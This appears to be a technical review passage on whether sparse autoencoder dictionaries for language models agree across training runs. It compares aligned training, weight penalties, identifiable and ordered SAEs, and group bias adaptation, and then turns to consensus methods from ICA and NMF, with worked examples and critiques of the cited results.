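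In published SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the alignment scores form two peaks, with many latents close to 1 and a substantial share near 0. Huben (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, had described a similar split in how closely each atom matched its nearest neighbor in a larger dictionary, with peaks near 0.3 and 1. On one Pythia SAE, Brzozowski and Chung found a correlation of 0.65 between that measure and the alignment score, so low-scoring latents were mostly ones the larger dictionary had missed. They conjecture that these latents are uninterpretable artifacts of training. The evidence for this conjecture is weaker, since the correlation with automatic interpretability scores was only 0.32.

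A small example shows why 1 is a natural target for $w \cdot a$. Suppose an SAE has one latent, no biases and a single activation $x$ to reconstruct. Perfect reconstruction requires $x = (w \cdot x)\,a$, so $x$ must be a multiple $c$ of the atom $a$. Substituting $x = ca$ gives $ca = c\,(w \cdot a)\,a$, which holds only if $w \cdot a = 1$. The argument holds only loosely for a real SAE, which has biases and many latents active at once. For example, if a latent has an encoder bias of −0.5 and its atom is present at strength 2, it needs $w \cdot a = 1.25$ to output 2.

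### Forcing the score to one

Aligned training gives every latent a score of exactly 1 throughout training. The optimizer adjusts a free row $r_i$, and the SAE computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = r_i + \frac{1 - r_i \cdot a_i}{\|a_i\|^2}\,a_i$$

If the atom is (1, 0) and the free row is (0.2, 0.5), their inner product is 0.2. That is 0.8 below the required 1, so the formula adds 0.8 times the atom, and the encoder row becomes (1.0, 0.5). The rows whose inner product with the atom is 1 form a flat surface perpendicular to the atom, and the formula moves the free row straight onto it without adding a coefficient to tune.

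The formula sets only the part of the row along the atom. The perpendicular part, here the 0.5, can still take any value, and an SAE needs that freedom to distinguish similar atoms. Suppose the dictionary also contains the atom (0.6, 0.8). Under full weight tying, where each encoder row is a copy of its atom, the first latent has the row (1, 0) and responds to the second atom with 0.6. The row (1, −0.75) also has a score of 1, but its response to the second atom is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

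Full tying seems to reduce accuracy for this reason. Brzozowski and Chung found that it reduced dead latents but reconstructed less well than ordinary training. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) has similar evidence from much smaller SAEs. Their training error was lower in every representation tested when the encoder learned its own weights instead of copying the decoder's.

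### Reconstruction, dead latents and agreement

Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on 50 million tokens, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With ReLU SAEs, aligned training reconstructed better at all three widths and all four strengths of the sparsity penalty. With TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, they show gains in what they call the low-sparsity regime. On Gemma, aligned training still reconstructed better when they trained on 500 million tokens.

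The constraint improves reconstruction even though an ordinary SAE can represent everything an aligned one can. Since the ordinary SAE's best possible fit is at least as good, the gain must come from training that gets closer to the best fit. Much of the gain probably comes from having fewer dead latents. About 20% of latents died in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents, compared with almost none under aligned training. An encoder row with a score of 1 cannot shrink to zero, so the latent keeps responding to its own atom unless a strongly negative bias silences it.

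Brzozowski and Chung compared TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents and $k=20$. Throughout training, they tracked the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbor in a second run. Aligned runs were always closer to each other than unaligned runs were, and the gap opened early and kept widening. The paper plots the distances without stating values, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The difference developed during training, so it is at least the right kind of evidence, unlike the final agreement between archetypal SAEs that share a starting point.

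The gain could be overstated for two reasons. First, the average includes dead latents, which stay near their random starting positions. If 20% of latents were dead, with a nearest-neighbor cosine of about 0.1, and the rest agreed at 0.8, the average would be 0.66. Reviving the dead latents could raise it to 0.80 without making any other latent more reproducible. Second, training was short. Brzozowski and Chung report reconstruction and dead latents at 500 million tokens but not agreement, so ordinary runs might catch up if they trained for longer.

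### Whether the constraint removes a rotation

The constraint doesn't rule out any dictionary, because the atoms remain unrestricted and for any atom $a$ there is an encoder row with a score of 1, namely $a/\|a\|^2$. It removes one degree of freedom from each encoder row, which on Gemma 2 2B leaves 2,303 out of 2,304. The algebra therefore doesn't support Brzozowski and Chung's alternative explanation of the gain, that the constraint removes a rotational freedom. In their account, separate encoders and decoders leave this freedom, which lets runs reach different but equally good dictionaries.

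Linear autoencoders make the point more precisely. These have no ReLU and no sparsity rule, and they have no more latents than dimensions. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, worked out all their solutions. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing the weights by

$$W_{enc} \to G\,W_{enc}, \qquad W_{dec} \to W_{dec}\,G^{-1}$$

leaves every reconstruction unchanged. With one latent and one-dimensional data, the best solutions are all the pairs of weights whose product is 1, such as (2, 0.5) or (0.1, 10). An alignment score of 1 is the same condition, so imposing it excludes none of them. This carries over to more latents, because every best solution has $W_{enc}W_{dec} = I$ and all its scores are already 1.

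A penalty on the squared weights removes some of this freedom. In one dimension, it leaves two solutions, in which the encoder and decoder weights are equal and either both positive or both negative. Kunin and colleagues proved that, in general, the penalty makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder at every point where the gradient is zero. But the latents can still rotate among themselves. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) shows that using a different penalty strength for each latent removes this rotational freedom, leaving only changes of sign at the best solutions.

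Sparsity already rules out most rotations in an SAE, because rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense. Gerasimov and colleagues trace much of the remaining ambiguity to low-dimensional regions that runs share but divide differently. Every way of dividing such a region can satisfy the alignment constraint, which applies to each latent separately, so the constraint cannot single one out. Aligned training more likely helps by keeping latents alive and making training more efficient.

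### Penalizing large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a term for the size of the weights to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{sparse}(z) + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_p^p + \|W_{dec}\|_p^p\right)$$

With $p=1$, the new term is the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 weight penalty), and with $p=2$ it is the sum of their squares (an L2 weight penalty). Both penalize weights, whereas the L1 penalty in an L1 SAE penalizes the latents' activations. A TopK SAE does not need the middle term.

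Most SAEs hold every atom at length one, so only the encoder's part of an L2 penalty influences training. The squared entries of each atom sum to 1, which fixes the decoder's part at the number of latents. An L1 penalty still affects atoms of length one, because the sum of their absolute entries is smallest when they point along a coordinate axis. Favoring those directions is questionable in a language model, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary.

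The L2 penalty acts on the part of the encoder row that aligned training does not determine. Among all rows with a score of 1 for the atom (1, 0), the shortest is (1, 0), with a squared length of 1. The row (1.0, 0.5) has a squared length of 1.25, so training will keep the extra 0.5 only if it improves reconstruction enough. The penalty also shortens the part along the atom, and if a latent contributes too little, the loss is lowest when its row is zero. Kunin and colleagues showed an exact version of this effect in linear autoencoders, where the solution omits any principal direction whose squared singular value is below $\lambda$ when the encoder and decoder weights are both penalized.

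### Agreement on handwritten digits

Jedryszek and Crook first tried the penalties on MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents from three seeds. The results below are for a tied start and atoms of length one. A latent is strictly shared if it matches the same partner by encoder row and by atom.

| Weight penalty | Mean maximum cosine | Atoms with a match above 0.7 | Strictly shared, all latents | Strictly shared, live latents |
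|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 0.55 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

The L2 penalty raised the percentage of live latents that were strictly shared from 1.7% to 22.5%, the best result in the comparison. Part of the rise comes from having fewer live latents, since the last two columns imply that at least 44% of latents died under this penalty. Over the whole dictionary, the L1 penalty did slightly better, with about 221 shared latents against 197 for L2, and hardly any latents died. The tied start also mattered, because with separate starts no penalty brought the strictly shared percentage of live latents above 2.9%.

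In the L1 row, the penalty seems to have changed the encoder much more than the atoms. The share of atoms with a good match rose by only about three percentage points, while the strict share, which also requires similar encoder rows, rose eightfold. This is probably because some pixels near the edge of these images are always blank. The encoder weights for a blank pixel don't affect the output, so without a penalty they keep their random starting values and make the rows differ between runs. Any weight penalty shrinks these weights toward zero.

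### Agreement on Pythia-70M and its cost

On a language model, the atoms themselves also agreed better across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and values of $k$ from 40 to 320, with either no penalty or an L2 penalty of $\lambda_w = 10^{-4}$. With the penalty, the strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%, and their mean maximum cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The share of atoms with a match above 0.7 rose from under 10% to about 50%. Steering the model with single latents also succeeded more often.

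Training this way also killed about 90% of the latents, and at $k=40$ only 1,699 of the 16,384 were still alive. TopK probably makes this worse, because once the penalty has shrunk an encoder row, its latent is rarely among the $k$ largest. The reconstruction loss then rarely pushes the row back up, while the penalty keeps shrinking it.

At $k=40$, 35% of 1,699 latents is about 600 strictly shared latents, while under 2% of 16,384 is at most about 330. The number of reproducible latents may therefore have only about doubled, even though their share rose more than tenfold.

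The definition of a live latent also favors higher agreement scores. For this comparison, Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as dead if the cosine between its encoder row and its atom was below 0.1, whether or not it ever fired. Brzozowski and Chung's results suggest that latents whose encoder row and atom point in unrelated directions recur least. The filter can therefore remove latents that fire but would have lowered the score.

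The experiment lacks an important control, an unpenalized SAE with about 1,700 latents. Narrower SAEs often share a larger fraction of their latents across runs even without a penalty. If the control matched the penalized SAE's agreement across runs, the penalty would be an indirect way of choosing a smaller width. Lower agreement would mean that the penalty selects or shapes latents in a way that width alone does not. Jedryszek and Crook call this comparison a key next step, and they interpret the L2 penalty mainly as a way of limiting the dictionary's effective size.

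Another of their measurements fits that interpretation, at least at small $k$. They computed the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms in the same dictionary, a measure of how much the atoms overlap. At $k=40$, it was 0.043 for the unpenalized SAE and 0.042 for the atoms that remained under the penalty, so the penalty seems to have removed atoms without spreading the rest further apart. At $k=320$, it fell from 0.035 to 0.028, which suggests that the penalty also reshaped the dictionary somewhat. The effect may also be specific to TopK. In BatchTopK SAEs, the L2 penalty lowered the cosines between encoder rows and atoms overall and did not produce a separate group of well-aligned latents. Jedryszek and Crook did not measure agreement between those runs.

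### An unusually low baseline

The unpenalized SAEs on Pythia-70M agreed far less than similar SAEs in other studies. Their mean maximum cosine of at most 0.32 is not far above chance, since the nearest of 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.18 with a given atom. Lim and colleagues measured 0.79 on the same layer of the same model. Their SAEs also used TopK, a tied start and unit-length atoms, but had 8,192 latents and $k=64$ and were trained on a billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose found 30% for much wider SAEs on Llama 3 8B, also far above Jedryszek and Crook's baseline of under 2%.

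Lim and colleagues' ordinary SAEs also had many more reproducible latents than the penalized ones. About 5,250 latents (64%) in an ordinary SAE recurred in both other runs, while the penalized SAE at $k=40$ had about 850 live latents with a match above 0.7. Independent runs can therefore find directions in this layer beyond the 1,699 survivors.

Too little training could produce such a low baseline, and good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) found an even longer delay in a small transformer trained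 on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. In three Pythia models, including Pythia-70M, reconstruction also stopped improving before agreement did.

If Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalized runs were still close to their random starting weights, the penalty may have helped mainly by erasing what remained of those weights. In that case, longer training would have done the same while keeping more of the dictionary. Training with and without the penalty until agreement between runs levels off would show whether the penalty changes the final result or only how quickly runs reach it.

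## Conditioning the dictionary and ordering its latents

Unlike aligned training and a weight penalty, three other methods offer a theoretical reason for two runs to reach the same dictionary. They change the SAE or its loss so that a theorem favors a single dictionary, and experiments then test whether training finds it. An identifiable SAE (iSAE) keeps atoms that fire together nearly perpendicular, an ordered SAE gives every latent a rank, and group bias adaptation limits how often each latent fires.

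### Restricted isometry

The spark condition guarantees that two different $k$-sparse codes never produce exactly the same activation. An SAE that reconstructs imperfectly needs more than this, because it can also confuse codes whose activations are merely close. Let $D$ now be the matrix whose columns are the unit-length atoms. It has the restricted isometry property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

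for every sufficiently sparse code $z$. Perpendicular atoms give $\delta = 0$. Two $k$-sparse codes differ in at most $2k$ entries. So if the property holds for $2k$-sparse codes with $\delta$ well below 1, codes that are far apart produce activations that are far apart.

If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9, replacing one with the other at strength 1 changes the code by a squared distance of 2 but the activation by only 0.2. A small reconstruction error can then determine which of the two latents fires.

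Verifying the property means checking every combination of atoms, which is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version that covers only the combinations that occur. They take two inputs, pool the latents that are active on either one, and require the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those latents. Researchers can estimate this $\delta$ from samples, but the estimate applies only to data like the sample.

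### What iSAE changes

A TopK SAE allows only positive activations, so it needs two latents to represent a direction and its opposite. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes keeping the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so that one latent can represent two opposed concepts. This also removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms, which violate restricted isometry as badly as possible because they cancel out when activated equally.

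iSAE adopts these signed latents and adds a penalty on overlapping atoms. For each input, the penalty takes the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly before the sparsity rule applies, and computes

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} (a_i \cdot a_j)^2$$

This is zero when all the atoms in $S$ are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it averages about 0.10, which serves as a baseline for the results below. Nelson and colleagues add the penalty to the loss with a weight of 0.1 and report that it takes almost no extra compute.

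A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the encoder's single pass with five steps. Starting from $z^{(0)} = 0$, each step computes

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\left(M z^{(t-1)} + W(x - b)\right)$$

where $M$ is a learned matrix. To see what the repetition can do, ignore the offset $b$ and set $W = D^\top$ and $M = I - D^\top D$. Each step then adds $D^\top(x - Dz)$ to the previous code, so the encoder looks at what it has not yet reconstructed and corrects itself. This gets around the limit that O'Neill and colleagues proved for one-pass encoders. Training took 10–15% longer with 4,096 latents. But $M$ has one weight for every pair of latents, which is 17 million at that width and would be 17 billion at 131,072, so the method may not scale as easily as Nelson and colleagues suggest.

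### Equal dictionaries with different codes

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still describe an input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary that allows two descriptions of the same activation. In two dimensions with $k=2$, a dictionary could contain the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two tilted unit atoms along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The activation (3, 3) is the sum of 3 times each of the first two atoms, or of about 2.24 times each of the tilted ones. One SAE can use the first pair and another the second, with identical dictionaries and reconstructions.

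The theorem shows only that this can happen. Its dictionary squeezes all the atoms into $k$ dimensions, and nothing in SAE training should encourage that. The theorem is still a good reason to compare codes directly. To measure code overlap, Nelson and colleagues pair the atoms of two SAEs by Hungarian matching, run both SAEs on the same input, and divide the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one. With $k = 40$, a code overlap of 0.5 means that the two SAEs share about 27 of their 40 active latents.

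### When both have to match

A companion theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes. The main conditions are:

- Both dictionaries satisfy approximate restricted isometry at some level $\delta < 1$.
- Every atom is the only one shared by some two observed sets of active latents, so no two latents always fire together.
- Within each observed set, the activation strengths vary enough to fill some volume in $k$ dimensions.
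- The activations have bounded length, and both SAEs reconstruct every one of them to within a small distance $\varepsilon$.

After reordering and sign changes, each atom $a_i$ then lies close to its partner $a_i'$:

$$\|a_i - a_i'\| \le \left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{4\sqrt{k}}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how varied the activation strengths are. The codes satisfy a similar bound, and both bounds shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$.

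The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. Each set of active latents spans a subspace of activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct well, each subspace in one must nearly coincide with a subspace in the other. Where two subspaces from the same SAE intersect in a single line, that line gives the direction of one atom.

After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalized the argument in the proof checker Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak, because the varied examples also have to share a set of active latents in the second SAE. They replaced it with the volume condition above. The geometric core of the proof is now checked in Lean, but the step that derives the varied examples from the volume condition is proved only on paper.

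The theorem covers only very small errors. Its proof requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}$$

Even in the best case, with perpendicular atoms and activations of length one, this limit is less than 0.007 at $k=40$. On Pythia-160M, iSAE's mean squared error was 0.179, so a typical error had a length of about 0.42, roughly 60 times the limit. The theorem explains why conditioning might help, but it gives no guarantee for the trained SAEs.

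### Results on artificial and real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on artificial 768-dimensional activations, each combining 40 of 4,096 random atoms. TopK runs had a dictionary similarity (PW-MCC) of 0.606 and a code overlap of 0.113. Signed latents raised these figures to 0.935 and 0.487, and the multi-step encoder raised them further, to a nearly perfect 0.999 and 0.997. The penalty made no difference because random atoms are already nearly perpendicular, but when the true atoms came in clusters, it raised dictionary similarity from 0.804 to 0.843.

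The comparison with TopK is somewhat unfair, because the artificial activation strengths were negative as often as positive. The TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent them but had only 4,096.

The results on real activations, again with 4,096 latents and $k=40$, were quite different. The last column gives results using orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's encoder. This greedy search picks atoms from the finished dictionary one at a time.

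| Model | SAE | Error | Atom overlap $\mathcal{R}$ | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Code overlap, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
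| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On Pythia-160M, signed latents alone gave the best agreement. Two AbsTopK runs shared about 31 of the 40 latents active on an input, compared with about 23 for TopK. The latents they didn't share were mostly weak, since the distance between the two codes was only 21% of a typical code's length, compared with 49% for TopK. But AbsTopK had higher error than TopK on both models, although Zhu and colleagues had found that it represents activations more faithfully.

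The penalty brought the overlap between atoms close to that of random directions, but on Pythia-160M, dictionary similarity and the code overlap from the SAE's own encoder both fell. With greedy search, the penalty raised code overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. So the penalized dictionaries do determine the codes better, but the encoder did not produce more consistent codes from them. On DINOv2, the encoder's code overlap rose from 0.524 to 0.585, although dictionary similarity fell slightly.

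The multi-step encoder had the lowest error on both models but also the worst agreement, below even plain TopK. AbsTopK and iSAE had the highest error and the best agreement on both models. No single variant achieved both the lower error and the better stability claimed in the abstract. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training failing to find the best fit, and add that the SAEs may be too small for the data. The extra matrix $M$ may also give runs more ways to differ. The paper reports no spread across seeds, so the smaller gaps, such as 0.873 against 0.858, could be noise.

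### Crowded atoms

Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms recur more often than isolated ones, which complicates the case for pushing atoms apart. Crowding alone could identify the stable latent in a stable–unstable pair 82% of the time. The activations of crowded latents also matched better across runs than those of isolated latents (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.87), so the crowded latents were not just passing the cosine threshold by happening to match a neighbor.

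This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns atoms that fire together. Lim and colleagues found that a stable latent's activations are almost uncorrelated with those of its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary. But iSAE's penalty covers $2k$ latents per input, and the half that just miss firing probably include close neighbors of the active ones. The penalty may therefore be breaking up crowded groups that runs would otherwise have found reliably. That would explain the drop in dictionary similarity, but nobody has tested it.

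### Ordering the latents

In an ordinary SAE, any order of the latents is as good as any other. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this freedom by training every prefix of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p_\ell\,\Big\|x - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i a_i\Big\|^2$$

The SAE computes its TopK code as usual, and then the loss keeps only the latents with index up to $\ell$. The weight $p_\ell$ sets how much each prefix counts. The first latent contributes to every prefix and the last to only one, so training puts the most useful atoms first. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2025, use the same idea with only a handful of prefix lengths, so latents between two of those lengths can still trade places. (HierarchicalTopK varies the number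 of active latents instead.)

Ordering alone removes only a harmless difference between runs, since the usual measures of agreement all match atoms before comparing them. It is more valuable when it also fixes the atoms' directions, as it does for autoencoders with perpendicular atoms. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) proves that the ordered loss for these autoencoders has a single best solution, the principal components in order of variance. Suppose the data have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Any two perpendicular atoms together reconstruct the data perfectly, but a first atom at angle $\theta$ to the higher-variance axis leaves an error of $4\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$ when used alone, which is smallest at $\theta = 0$.

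This proof does not apply to SAEs, which have more atoms than dimensions. Wang and colleagues prove their own theorem for such dictionaries, in which the spark condition determines the atoms' directions and the ordering determines only their sequence, from most to least frequent.

Even this claim is too strong. A counterexample is data in which each input is one of two atoms, equally often and at strength 1, and the two atoms have a cosine of 0.8. The SAE has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time, and the loss weights both prefixes equally. With the true atoms, the full dictionary has no error and the first latent alone has an error of 0.5, for an average of 0.25. If the first latent instead points midway between the two atoms and fires on every input, the error is 0.1 for both prefixes. The ordered loss is therefore lower for the blend than for the true atoms, even though these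 data meet the theorem's stated conditions.

### How much ordering helped

Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions, some far more common than others. Agreement across ten seeds was 0.664 for ordered SAEs and 0.572 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Similarity to the true atoms was 0.814 for ordered SAEs and 0.479 for TopK. The ordered SAEs also had the lowest error, which surprised Wang and colleagues. The experiment used unit sweeping, which freezes the latents in order, from first to last, so that later ones can learn too. In a follow-up with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs only matched the agreement of the other architectures, and their error was higher.

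On language models, the benefit was limited to the early latents. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using nine seeds and no unit sweeping. The first thousand or so latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less and reconstructed slightly worse. On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs agreed better than Matryoshka SAEs with random prefix lengths for only about the first 128 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefix lengths agreed better than ordered SAEs. Neither experiment included an ordinary TopK SAE, so it is unclear whether ordered SAEs agree better than ordinary ones.

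The late latents probably agree poorly across seeds because they barely train. Wang and colleagues also trained two ordered SAEs from the same seed on different text collections, and the dictionaries agreed at about 0.8 and had almost the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late latents had stayed near their shared starting positions. With different seeds, these latents would stay near different random positions.

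The order also varies too much between runs to replace matching. On Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between the positions of matched atoms was nearly 0.8. With that correlation, matched atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 are typically about 750 positions apart.

### Controlling how often latents fire

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues give an identifiability result that needs only as many samples as features, and propose an SAE training method called group bias adaptation. The method divides the latents into groups, ten by default, and gives each group a target activation frequency. In their main experiments, the targets decrease by a constant factor from 10% of inputs to 0.1%, so that some latents suit common features and others suit rare ones.

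The optimizer trains the weights on reconstruction error alone and does not update the encoder biases. A separate rule adjusts them every 50 steps. If a latent fires more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias in proportion to its strongest recent response. If it fires on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias. A latent between these limits keeps its bias, so the target acts only as an upper limit on how often it fires.

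The choice of targets rests on what the 2026 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* calls neuron resonance. In experiments on artificial data, latents learned a feature only if they fired at least about as often as the feature occurred, but not too much more often. For a feature with frequency $f$ in $d$ dimensions, the theory puts the workable firing rate $p$, up to logarithmic factors, at

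$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min\left(\sqrt{f},\; d f\right)$$

In a 1,536-dimensional space, a latent that fires on 0.01% to 1% of inputs could learn a feature that occurs in 0.01% of inputs.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every true feature within a fixed number of steps. The proof uses a single group with a fixed bias, and scales down the SAE's output until the latents no longer influence one another. It also assumes that:

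- The feature directions are random (Gaussian).
- Each input contains only a few features.
- All features are about equally common.
- No feature accompanies another too often. With $n$ features, the limit is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the inputs that contain either one.

The last assumption is hard to accept for language. With a million features, it would limit the co-occurrence of any pair to far less than 0.1%, and a feature for Paris surely occurs with one for France more often than that. The assumption also matters outside the proof, because recovery dropped sharply in simulations as co-occurrence approached the limit.

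The required width is another obstacle. If each input contains three equally strong features and latents fire on 1% of inputs, the theorem needs about a million latents per feature. In simulations where the latents did influence one another, three latents per feature were enough. The theorem also guarantees a latent for every feature but does not constrain the surplus latents, so two runs could both recover every feature and still disagree on most of their dictionaries.

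On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, group bias adaptation reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and better than L1. To measure agreement between runs, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents from three seeds and counted latents with a close match in both other runs. They counted only among the top 0.3% (about 200) and top 0.05% (about 33) of latents, ranked either by strongest activation or by how sharply that activation stood out. Group bias adaptation had more matches than TopK in all four comparisons, but fewer than L1 in three of them.

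This fits the earlier evidence that L1 SAEs agree better than TopK SAEs, and suggests that group bias adaptation may recover some of L1's agreement without its loss of accuracy. Plots of the full dictionaries also support this, showing fewer TopK latents with a match above 0.9. But the TopK SAE in those plots used 300 active latents in a 1,536-dimensional space. On smaller models, large values of $k$ lowered TopK's agreement, so a sparser TopK SAE might have narrowed the gap.

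## Consensus components from repeated ICA and matrix factorization

Every method so far changes how a single SAE trains to try to make separate runs agree. Brain researchers and geneticists had the same problem with older algorithms. Without changing the algorithm, they ran it many times and kept the components that recurred.

### Why these methods depend on the starting point

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover separate sources from recordings of their mixtures. In the standard example, each microphone at a cocktail party records a different mixture of the same voices. The model is $x = As$, with recordings $x$, unknown sources $s$ and an unknown mixing matrix $A$. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains that ICA, like principal component analysis, is a linear method, so each component is a weighted sum of the measurements. ICA chooses the weights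 that make the components as statistically independent as possible. In practice, it searches for directions in which the data look least like a bell curve. This search has many local optima. FastICA, a widely used algorithm, starts from random directions and stops at whichever optimum it reaches.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of nonnegative numbers, $X$, by the product $WH$ of two smaller nonnegative tables. For gene expression data, each column of $W$ is a group of genes that are active together, and $H$ contains the amount of each group in each sample. Even a perfect solution may not be unique. If every data point lies between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the data exactly, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 2) themselves. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) explains that, in general, replacing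 $W$ by $WQ$ and $H$ by $Q^{-1}H$ gives an equally good fit as long as both tables stay nonnegative. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the best fit is strongly NP-hard even with two components. Standard algorithms improve $W$ and $H$ in small steps from a starting guess, which influences the solution they reach. According to *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014), users often try several starting points and keep the best fit.

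### ICASSO

Keeping only the best run doesn't show which of its components are reliable, so Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO* (2003), compared individual components across runs. A component can be unreliable because the algorithm stopped at a poor optimum, or because the data sample was too small to determine it. Their software tests for the first problem by changing the random start, and for the second by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed. A user can also do both at once.

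ICASSO pools the components from all runs and computes the absolute correlation $|r_{ij}|$ between every pair. The absolute value is necessary because ICA leaves the sign of a component arbitrary. Each component begins as its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity until a chosen number remain. By default, this number equals the dimension of the data. Each cluster $C$ then gets a quality index, the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity to everything outside it:

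$$I_q(C) = \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C}|r_{ij}| \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar{C}|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in \bar{C}}|r_{ij}|$$

Here $\bar{C}$ contains all the components outside $C$. The index is 1 when the components in $C$ are identical and uncorrelated with all others. ICASSO represents the cluster by its centrotype, which stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm* defines as the member with the largest total similarity to the other members. The centrotype is therefore a component that one of the runs found.

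Suppose three runs each yield two components, in data scaled so that the correlation between two components is the inner product of their directions:

| Run | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The first components are identical apart from a sign, so they form a cluster with an index of 1. The second components have absolute correlations of 0, 0.6 and 0.8 with one another. They form the other cluster because they are even less similar to the first components, and their index is (3 + 2 × 1.4)/9, or about 0.64. ICASSO still returns a centrotype for this cluster, (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the user has to notice the low index. Even 0.64 overstates how similar the components are, because the formula counts each component's perfect correlation with itself. Three unrelated components would have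 an index of 0.33, though this minimum drops to 0.01 with 100 runs.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the method on a two-minute recording of a brain's magnetic field from 122 sensors, which they reduced to 20 dimensions. They ran FastICA 15 times, producing 300 components. Among the seven most stable clusters were ones that matched eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch. The fourth most stable cluster had no known explanation, although it came back in repeated experiments. A stable component is evidence of a regular pattern in the data, but the pattern may not come from the brain.

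### The NMF consensus matrix

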